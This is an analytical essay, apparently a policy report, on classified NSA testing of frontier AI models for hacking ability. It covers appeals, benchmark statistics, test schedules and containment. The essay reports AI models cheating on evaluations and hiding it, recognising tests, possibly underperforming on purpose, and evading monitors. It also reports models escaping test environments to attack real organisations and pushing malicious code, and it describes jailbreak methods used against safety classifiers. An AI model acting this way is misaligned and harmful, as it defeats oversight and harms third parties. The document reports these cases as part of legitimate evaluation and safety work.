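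The secret testing led to an unclassified safeguard. NNSA used what its testers had learned to write a list of risk indicators, which are signs that distinguish a conversation about building a weapon from one about nuclear power, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the indicators with Anthropic, which turned them into a classifier that screens conversations as they happen.

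The two sides also had to check that the classifier worked without NNSA revealing classified information or Anthropic revealing its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones, some dangerous and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the artificial prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

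In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, so 96.2% of its labels were correct. Those three figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were dangerous, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%. In real traffic, by contrast, almost everyone who asks about nuclear matters has an innocent reason. If a million people asked and 100 of them meant harm, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless conversations would raise about 10,000 false alarms and catch about 95 of the 100.

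The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of Claude's real traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic found that a second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than the artificial test, though Anthropic does not give the number of prompts.

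Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with NNSA. According to the Department of Energy's *AI*, NNSA also leads the US government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk.

In October 2024 President Biden gave NNSA 120 days to work towards rapid, systematic testing of AI models, with infrastructure for both classified and unclassified tests. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* describes NNSA's AI infrastructure as too limited to evaluate models quickly for nuclear threats. The fund, which pays for upgrades to federal computer systems, is supporting NNSA with $28.4 million, but the money must also cover the agency's work on wildfires and other emergencies.

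The NSA could copy much of the nuclear approach when its testers find a hole in a model's safeguards, but the approach is harder to apply to hacking. The basic science of nuclear weapons is about 80 years old, so a list of warning signs should stay useful for a long time, whereas hacking methods change constantly. Harmless and harmful requests are also harder to tell apart, because a company testing its own network asks a model for much the same help as an intruder would. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June had this problem and flagged more harmless coding requests.

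NNSA also tested models for a year before it and Anthropic began building the safeguard, while the order allows up to 30 days. In Anthropic's account, NNSA gave feedback and the company decided how to respond, whereas NSA's director has to decide whether a model is covered.

### What the developer learns

The order does not require anyone to give the developer reasons for a designation. Officials may share "assessments" with developers, but it is unclear what these include. Axios took the term to cover the threshold, but it could refer only to the results for a particular model.

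A yes without a score would be of limited use to the developer, which couldn't tell whether its model had only just reached the threshold or far exceeded it. It would therefore have to guess whether a smaller version was also covered. The score and the threshold would settle this, but they are probably classified.

An unclassified summary might be more useful than either number to the people who run the launch. They might learn from it, for example, that the model completed long intrusions without human help but rarely avoided detection. They could then decide which customers should get the model first and which safeguards to strengthen.

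Companies told Axios they wanted to know early whether models under development were likely to be covered. But officials have no deadline to reply, so a developer that asks early may still have to delay its launch.

### Why there is no route of appeal

On the day Trump signed the order, Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that NSA would decide using a benchmark that developers could not see or contest. Breaking Defense quoted his post in *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

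He seems to be right that there is no appeal. The order contains no procedure for one, and because it creates no enforceable rights, a developer can't sue under it to get an explanation or a second test. The developer could try suing under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies' decisions. But courts normally hear these cases only if the decision is final and has legal consequences. A designation does not by itself oblige the developer to do anything, so a judge would probably dismiss the case without considering whether the score was right.

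Companies have better prospects of challenging a label in court when it has consequences. After a contract dispute over military use, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Defense One reports that a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action.

A designation by NSA could matter in a similar way, since Wilson Sonsini considers a covered model a strong candidate for export controls. But the developer would then face a different obstacle, because Congress exempted decisions under the export control statute from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. The developer would mostly have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, and neither argument requires a judge to examine NSA's test.

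The classification rules include an appeals process, but it covers only decisions to keep information secret. Anyone authorised to hold classified information can challenge its classification before an impartial official or panel, and can then appeal to an interagency panel. The rules forbid officials to classify information to hide an error, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. A developer's cleared employee who suspected that NSA was hiding a badly built test could therefore bring a challenge. If the employee won, the test would no longer be secret, but the designation would stand.

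People without clearances can't use that process, and they have had little success with public records law. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the campaign group Protect Democracy sued for records of the framework and in September received 132 pages, with nearly everything of substance blacked out. So a developer that doubts its designation can't expect much help from outside experts.

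Officials could defend the lack of an appeal on practical grounds. The developer would have to see a task to show that it was faulty, and could then train its next model on it. A hearing might also last longer than the delay the developer was complaining about. These are fair objections to a full hearing, but they don't rule out a second test by different people.

The Federation of American Scientists' proposal to have federally funded research centres assess the models comes close to this, though cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The centres already work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would probably be better at catching honest mistakes than at resisting pressure from officials who wanted a particular answer.

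Developers have less need of a formal appeal when an evaluation is public, because outsiders can dispute the result. In a classified test, a mistake like UK AISI's misconfigured router could push a model over the threshold without the developer finding out. Even NIST's AITE programme, which hides its test data, plans to publish the task, the scoring method, the score and the uncertainty for each model, so a developer with a strange result could compare it with its rivals' results and ask NIST for an explanation.

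Cooley contrasts NSA's secret threshold with the public criteria in the European Union's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and can later ask for a reassessment. Training compute is a crude measure of danger, because a small model that hacks well could fall below the threshold. But a developer can work out before training starts whether its model will exceed it.

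An American developer's best substitute for an appeal is probably the access agreement it negotiates before handing over the model. It can ask for an unclassified written summary of the reasons for any designation, permission for one of its cleared engineers to read the transcripts, and a second run if that engineer finds a fault in the set-up. NSA may refuse, but the developer has more bargaining power before the test than after it.

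## What a classified score shows compared with a public one

A developer that negotiates well might learn its model's score as well as the designation. How useful the score is depends partly on statistics, which apply equally to classified and public benchmarks, and partly on who can check it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, since nobody outside the process knows how many tasks NSA uses. Suppose the threshold is 50% and a model solves 23 of 40 tasks, a score of 57.5%. The 40 tasks are only a sample of those that testers could have written, and another 40 of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score. A 95% interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated so that it would contain the true success rate in about 95 of 100 such tests. Wilson's method, which suits small samples, gives an interval from about 42% to just over 71%, so a model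 whose true success rate is well below the threshold could have produced this result.

If the model solved 230 of 400 tasks, the score would be the same, but the interval would run from about 53% to 62%, entirely above the 50% threshold. A model whose true success rate is 45% would reach the threshold by luck nearly one time in three on the short test and about one time in forty on the long one. Long tests are hard to build in secret because only cleared experts can write and check the tasks.

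Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume that success on one task is independent of success on another. If ten of the 40 tasks involve the same product, a model will tend to solve or fail most of them together.

Officials could reply that the threshold is simply a rule about these 40 tasks, so a model that scores 23 is above it. That would settle the designation, but the people who run networks care about attacks that weren't on the test.

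The number of attempts allowed per task can matter even more than the number of tasks. A model that solves a task one time in five has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Suppose a model always solves ten of a benchmark's 40 tasks, solves 20 of them one time in five, and never solves the other ten. If testers count a task as solved when any attempt succeeds, the model's expected score rises from 35% with one attempt per task to about 70% with ten.

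| Attempts per task | Expected number of tasks solved | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 35% |
| 3 | 19.8 | 49% |
| 4 | 21.8 | 55% |
| 10 | 27.9 | 70% |

Allowing a fourth attempt raises the expected score above the threshold, although the model hasn't changed. A developer that learns only the score and the threshold can't tell how much of the result comes from the number of attempts allowed.

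### Leaked answers

Secrecy helps most by keeping test problems out of training data. SWE-bench Verified is a public benchmark of 500 problems from open-source software projects. In each, a model has to fix a bug, and automatic tests check the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company used one model to question three others about the problems, and that all three had seen at least some of the material in training. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the task and the exact fix when given only a problem's ID number.

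Keeping a benchmark private makes it much less likely that models have learned the solutions in training, but doesn't fully protect tasks based on real events. In one case, GPT-5.2 knew a detail that the hidden tests required because it had information from the software's release notes. The same could happen with a classified task. If NSA based one on a foreign intrusion and a security company later published an account of it, newer models might learn the solution without anyone leaking the benchmark. The agency would have to keep checking its tasks against what others publish.

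Models can also find answers during the test. CAISI searched its old test records in 2025 and found models looking up published solutions to hacking challenges. An isolated network prevents such lookups, but it would not have fixed another fault CAISI found, where someone had accidentally left a solution in a configuration file inside the test.

### Repeating tests and comparing models

As with classified tests, few outsiders can rerun the best public hacking tests. UK AISI publishes results from its cyber ranges, but another laboratory would need the range and the same version of the model to reproduce them. Readers can still notice when the test conditions change, because the results are published.

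AISI used to give models internet access during cyber tests, to match the tools a real attacker would have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most testing, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

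Scores from before and after the pause may not be comparable, because a model that can look things up online has an advantage. AISI explained the change, so readers know to allow for it. If NSA changed its rules between testing two models, the second developer might never learn that its model's test was harder or easier than its rival's.

NSA should be able to compare models well as long as the test conditions stay fixed. Developers often test their own models with their own tools and budgets, which makes their published scores hard to compare. As a single tester, NSA can run every model the same way and keep the result for each task.

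Those task-by-task results help show whether one model is better than another. If a second model solves 18 of the 40 invented tasks, against 23 for the first, someone who has only the two totals can't rule out luck. But if the first model solved all 18 of those tasks and five more, the evidence that it is better is stronger. If two equally able models got different results on five tasks, the same model would solve all five only one time in 16. The developer would probably not see its rival's total or the results for each task.

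Outsiders also can't combine a classified score with other evidence the way Epoch AI did with the public tests of Mythos Preview. NSA staff can, because they can read every public evaluation and compare it with their own results. If a model ranked near the top in public tests and near the bottom in the classified one, they would have good reason to look for a fault in their own set-up.

### Finding mistakes in the test

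Public benchmarks have contained many mistakes, even after correction. SWE-bench Verified was a corrected version of an older test. In 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI later audited 138 of those 500, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

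In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, such as a particular function name, so they rejected correct fixes. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the instructions didn't request. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that its model had difficulty solving. But it amounts to about 82 flawed problems, so a model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score at most about 84%. The best published score was 80.9% when OpenAI stopped reporting results in February 2026.

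OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then audited it as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and retracts the recommendation. Some broken tasks reject correct work, and others accept incomplete work. The best models had reached 80.3%, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks.

A model can get a top score without the ability that the test is meant to measure. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that a program built to exploit weaknesses in the scoring got 100% on six of eight benchmarks without solving a single task, and about 98% and 73% on the other two.

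The SWE-bench Verified case gives mixed evidence on whether anyone would have corrected these tests if they had been secret. OpenAI both produced and audited the benchmark, so a determined owner can find its own mistakes. But it took 18 months, during which the whole industry used the test and could see that progress had slowed. NIST describes a separate fault, found by users, that let models search a project's history for information about later versions of the code. NSA would have far fewer users to report such faults, and every engineer in an audit would need a clearance.

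CAISI's own experience is closer to the classified case. It used a private version of CVE-Bench, a test in which models must exploit a known software flaw. GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server with a specially crafted request. Instead, it sent endless random data until the server stopped responding, and the automatic scoring counted this as a success. NIST reports that at least 4.8% of attempts on this private test succeeded through cheating, compared with 0.3% on each of the two public benchmarks it examined. The tests are of different kinds, so secrecy may not have caused the gap.

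CAISI found this cheating on its own, by searching its records with an AI tool and having people confirm the results. The developers of the public CVE-Bench had meanwhile published fixes for loopholes in their version, and CAISI planned to adopt them. A private test that shares tasks with a public one can benefit from such fixes, but NSA would have to find and fix every loophole in a wholly secret test itself.

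A few such errors could change a designation. Suppose the threshold is 50% on a 40-task benchmark. A model that passed 21 tasks, two of them by cheating, would really have solved 19 and would belong below the threshold. The opposite error is harder to notice. When a broken task makes success impossible, every model fails it, and the developer has no reason to complain about a score that is too low. A dangerous model could therefore escape designation.

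The best protection against cheating is for people to read the records of what models did. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that staff manually review the records behind all the institute's published capability results, and that they know of no cheating that was missed in those results. This review is necessary because every model in the analysis tried to cheat at least some of the time. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

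In one case AISI had misconfigured a task so that no model could solve it. The model being tested kept trying and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems, which set off a security alert. NSA staff could catch the same kind of fault if they have time to read the records before the director decides.

### How closely the test resembles a real attack

NSA's benchmark could be much more realistic than any public one, because the agency can copy networks it defends and leave the alarms on. It may also learn later whether attackers used a high-scoring model for the kinds of intrusion the test predicted. Public testers seldom get such evidence, and without it nobody knows how well a benchmark score predicts real damage.

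But a model on an isolated classified network can't download tools or read about a target online, as a real attacker can. Testers can copy a library of tools onto the network, but they have to guess what the model would have looked for. They might accept this limitation because, as AISI's experience shows, a model with internet access can also attack people who have nothing to do with the test.

Outsiders have to trust that NSA's classified tests are realistic. Anyone can see that SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark, draws its problems from only 12 projects in one programming language, and can judge how relevant they are. NSA has the means to build a better test of real hacking ability and probably has done so, but its expertise is the only public evidence that its test is better.

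### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly detect when they are being tested. UK AISI tracks this in its pre-release tests and published its latest findings on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a summary by the Chinese news site iFeng. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

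A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on the answer. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a measurement that comes closer to behaviour. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit records for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how much the awareness changed the models' behaviour, or in which direction.

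Experiments suggest that a model's results in a safety test depend on what it believes the test is for. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how well six models responded to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during long tasks, both in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test substantially improved its results, and telling it a wrong purpose made them substantially worse.

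A small experiment on cheating found a different pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, telling the model it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative because the work took only a couple of days and covers one kind of task. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, which may explain why it had an effect when Hsu and Arnesen's plain statement did not.

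None of these studies measured hacking ability, but the same mechanism could distort a hacking score. A model that thinks the task is a test of its good behaviour might hold back, and NSA would underestimate its ability. A model that decides nothing is real might attack more freely than it would for a customer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found signs of the second problem when they recreated the AISI incident. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the real people it was targeting were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

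Secrecy doesn't solve this problem, because a model can recognise a test it has never seen. It may notice that the network is suspiciously tidy, that there are no real users, or that the instructions ask it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A classified system with no internet connection might look even more artificial. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognise evaluations, so the ability isn't confined to American models.

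Testers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it is deliberately underperforming, but this is becoming less reliable. According to iFeng's summary, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was about six minutes. A model that can do this much reasoning unwritten could also deliberately underperform without its written reasoning showing it.

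Reviewing only a model's actions has limits too. AISI asked models to escape from a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

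Some evaluators have already found that a model's awareness of being tested limits what they can conclude. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research saw so much of it in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it expected to learn little about the model's alignment (whether it reliably pursues its intended goals) without substantial further experiments. Ability is easier to test than alignment, because a model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, though a failure is harder to interpret.

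NSA could reduce the problem by telling the model truthfully that the test measures hacking ability and that it should do its best. It could also run some tasks with several explanations and see whether the score changes. If a model near the threshold scored much higher under one explanation than another, the higher score would be the safer guide to its ability. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models can tell a test from real use. NSA's real network data might help it build tasks that look less like tests, though nobody outside the process knows whether it takes any of these steps.

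### Independent technical assessors

A second team can find some of these faults more easily than the people who built the test. The federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants to involve could be that team. Universities, non-profit organisations and companies run these centres, mainly for the government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, there are 42 of them, sponsored by 12 federal agencies.

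The proposal follows the government's process for approving cloud services, in which independent assessors examine a product and officials then decide whether to authorise it. The centres can stay independent of developers because their sponsorship agreements restrict outside work.

The Federation considers the extra time and expense manageable because the centres already have contracts, buildings and staff. But a centre would also need enough AI chips to repeat the tests, and people who know how to get the best performance from a frontier model. Those people are scarce, and many work for the developers.

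If the centres examined every model, each designation would take longer. Developers would lose no time if the centres instead audited the benchmark once, and again after each major change. Such an audit could find broken tasks, loopholes in the scoring and an unreasonable attempt budget, but not an error that testers made while running a particular model. A sensible compromise would be to audit the benchmark in advance and repeat the test only for models close to the threshold, where statistical uncertainty matters most.

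There is also a reasonable case for leaving the work inside NSA. Every additional reader increases the risk that the most sensitive tasks will leak. NSA can update a test quickly when it sees a new method of attack, whereas an outside audit might delay the update. A single agency is easier to hold responsible for a bad decision than two that can blame each other. If the result is only a private warning to the government, an occasional mistake may do less harm than a slower process.

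These arguments are persuasive for a few tasks, but less so for the whole benchmark. NSA could withhold the most sensitive tasks and let a centre audit the rest, along with the scoring and the budget. Most of the faults in public benchmarks were ordinary, such as an automatic test that rejected correct answers, and an engineer can find such faults without knowing where a task came from.

The choice of centre also matters. The Federation's candidates include the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, but NSA sponsors that centre, so it would be a poor judge of NSA's work. MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute are more distant from NSA, although both work for the Defense Department.

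A centre under another department would be more independent. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new one at the Commerce Department that would measure and evaluate AI models and could recruit from the same pool of candidates as industry. But setting it up and getting security clearances for its staff would take time, and its sponsor would be the department that imposed export controls on Anthropic. One of the existing centres is more practical for the present benchmark.

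## Running the government testing period

Once NSA's director has designated a model and the developer has agreed terms, the access period of up to 30 days can begin. No agency or developer has published an account of such a period, but testers have described similar work elsewhere, so the main steps are fairly predictable. The developer hands over a frozen version of the model, and the testers set up their tools, test the model's ability and its safeguards, and report what they found. The developer then fixes what it can, and the testers test it again.

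*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to plan their internal workflows before the period opens and customers to prepare for delays. A simple calendar shows how little spare time there is.

### An invented schedule

In a hypothetical schedule, government access opens 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The government and the developer allow four days for set-up, 12 for tests and three for the report, which leaves 11 for fixes.

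| Days before partner release | Government testers | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 27 | Connect their tools, check that the test environment has no way out, run trial tasks | Delivers a fixed version and its documents, helps with the connection |
| 26 to 15 | Measure hacking ability and attack the safeguards | Leaves the version unchanged, answers questions, restores access if it fails |
| 14 to 12 | Write the report and an unclassified summary | Has cleared staff check the draft for factual errors |
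| 11 to 1 | Retest each fix | Repairs the safeguards, decides whether to narrow or delay the release |

The developer freezes one version so that every result refers to the same model. For a test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluator, the final version and a "railfree" one, along with the model's full written reasoning (METR, 2026). OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its program for running the model as an agent.

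A guide like this saves time, because a model can score badly if testers don't connect it to its tools properly. METR tested OpenAI's earlier o3 model in a relatively short time with only simple agent programs, and thought more effort could have raised the scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

Capability and safeguard tests can run at the same time. Capability tests mostly take machine time. A single run can last most of a day, but testers with enough chips can start many at once. Attacks on safeguards take more of people's time, because a specialist has to try an idea, study the response and think of another. Twelve calendar days contain only eight to ten working days, so an expired login that nobody fixes over a weekend noticeably reduces the time for testing.

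Testers also need time to work out what their results mean. METR tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent program. Counting cheating as failure gave about 11 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust, and relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

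If NSA's testers got a result like that near the end of their 12 days, they would have no time to fix the tasks and start again, so they should read the first transcripts while later tests are still running. AI tools can help with this. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning that detected many cases of cheating and helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

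The report should give the exact model version and settings, the steps that exposed each weakness and how often the attack worked, so that an engineer can reproduce the attack. If the steps are classified, uncleared engineers have to work from a description that omits them. The developer then chooses the repair, and testers try both the original attack and variations on it, since a narrow fix may stop only the example in the report. The developer should also check that the repair doesn't block too many harmless requests.

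If testers need three days to retest and one to write up the result, engineers have to deliver the last fix four days before release. That leaves them seven of the 11 days for fixes, which is enough for two attempts if each exchange about a secret attack takes three days.

### A new version 12 days before release

Now suppose the developer delivers a better version of the model 12 days before release, when the testers are on the last day of their report about the old one. Repeating the tests and the report takes 15 days, so they would finish three days after the release even if set-up took no time and nothing needed fixing. Another four days of set-up would make them a week late.

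The testers could cut the tests to nine days and still write a full report, but the developer would get it on the day of the release. Postponing the release would extend the government's access beyond the 30 days in the order, so both sides would have to agree. The developer could also release the old version to partners and keep the new one for later. This is the simplest option, but probably the least popular with the people who built the new version.

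How much testers need to repeat depends on what the developer changed. If the developer only adjusted a filter around the model, the capability results remain valid, because testers measured capability with the filter off. The results may no longer hold after further training, since a later snapshot may be better at hacking than the one tested, as UK AISI found with Mythos Preview.

Officials could save time by reviewing the developer's own tests of the new version. OpenAI already asks some outside experts to review its testing methods, while others test the models directly. Reviewing the developer's tests would work for unclassified tasks, but the developer can't rerun the classified ones, which are the reason the NSA is involved.

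An agreed freeze date would prevent most of the problem. In this schedule, new weights would have to arrive at least 19 days before release to allow for set-up, a full set of tests and a report, with no time left for fixes. Officials reportedly want versions as close to public release as possible, so a developer must nearly finish its model a month before the first partner gets it. Outside testers don't always get such a version. METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before release.

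### What joint testing has found

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of its testing with CAISI and UK AISI. These remain among the most detailed public descriptions of what government testers find when a developer helps them.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. In some circumstances, the flaws could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

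CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because OpenAI's other protections would block them. It then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, which tricks an AI agent into following an attacker's instructions, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws quickly, but a team with only 12 days might have dismissed them as harmless. CAISI had early access to the product and later attacked the released version, so it seems to have found the flaws after launch.

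UK AISI's work with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse took much longer. It began in May 2025 and continued until the release of GPT-5 in August, with meetings roughly every week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, or about one a week. At that pace, the 11 days for fixes in the invented schedule would be enough for one or two reports.

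Some of those weaknesses came from how OpenAI had configured its products and let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation. OpenAI fixed some problems by changing the product, some by changing how it enforced its policies, and others by retraining its classifiers. Towards the end, the institute still found universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings.

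Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of the classifiers that guard its models, including those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before the models were released. The testers found that a false claim of human review could get a request past an early classifier. They also disguised requests with ciphers and split harmful text into pieces that looked harmless. Later they built a system that automatically improved its own attacks, and used it to turn a weaker attack into an effective universal jailbreak. Testers found some of the weaknesses before release and others afterwards. Anthropic does not say how long the fixes took, but its redesign of the safeguards would have been hard to finish in 11 days.

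The companies chose which findings to publish, so the accounts can't show how often government testers miss flaws or how many fixes failed. NIST confirmed that the work led to security improvements. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits the developers with giving it the in-depth access it needed. Both institutes had reasons to speak well of the partnership, but the reported flaws are specific enough to make the accounts credible.

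Both companies concluded that ongoing work finds more problems than a single test before launch. A developer can apply this under the order by giving CAISI prototype safeguards, running on an older model, months before the 30 days begin. Testers could then find the ordinary weaknesses early and use the 30 days for problems that appear only when the safeguards run on the new model.

### How long outside testers usually get

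Thirty days is generous by recent private-sector standards. OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4, according to sources in a press report summarised by TechBriefly (2025). By April 2025, eight OpenAI employees and outside testers said they were getting "just days" with new models. METR later had access to GPT-5 four weeks before release.

These figures come from the minority of cases in which someone disclosed them. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen warns that they may not represent the industry, and that access seven days before a launch may not mean seven days of testing. The second warning also applies to the order's period, since only 12 of the 30 days in the invented schedule are for first tests.

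Specialists can spend longer than that on one system. METR's *Updates* lists two three-week exercises in 2026, in which one or two people attacked the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Both exercises turned up several new weaknesses. NSA could assign more people, but some of the work must be done in sequence because one discovery leads to the next.

Some dangers take longer to emerge than any of these periods. GPT-4's testers found some worrying abilities only after two months. A 30-day test would have missed them unless a larger team had found them sooner. Today's testers have better tools and know more about what to look for, but the models they test can also do far more.

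A short test also can't reproduce what happens when many people use a model. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch, despite heavy testing beforehand. More time might have helped, but so would more people with different ideas. It is sensible to keep testing after release, as the CAISI agreements allow. Testing only after release would be worse because, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out, testers would miss the period when the developer could still change the safeguards before launch.

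Some questions can't be settled by testing the model, however long the period. METR thought it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model showed less misbehaviour, it might be better behaved or better at avoiding detection. METR argued that outsiders can't tell which is true from ordinary pre-release tests and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

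### Keeping the test contained

Hacking tests often use a model without its usual safeguards and give it a network to attack and a strong reason to keep trying. In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each found that models in such tests had acted against real systems or people.

OpenAI models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They shared information across tests that should have been separate, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that they were mainly looking for ways to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with one another.

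OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. One of its teams saw disallowed internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue. The company already had tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these tools would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

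OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular had left a connection open. The instructions told Claude that there was none. The earliest case dated from April. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the access.

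UK AISI had deliberately connected the models it was testing to the internet. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and they shut down every run within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. But the activity had begun on 25 July, and staff caught it through general security monitoring because the test itself had no live monitoring.

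Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while AISI's rate was about one in 12. The figures aren't comparable, since the models, tasks and connections differed, but they do show that the rate in a particular test can be much higher than a low average across many tests. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions had made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because models with correct instructions sometimes did the same.

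All three organisations tightened their controls. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. AISI now requires a specific reason for internet access. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and had resumed them by the end of August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the rules it now asks outside testers to follow:

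- Run the test with no internet access by default, and check this before every evaluation.
- Have the model itself look for a way out first, under close human supervision, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds.
- Confirm that each task has a solution, because models facing an impossible task look for other routes.
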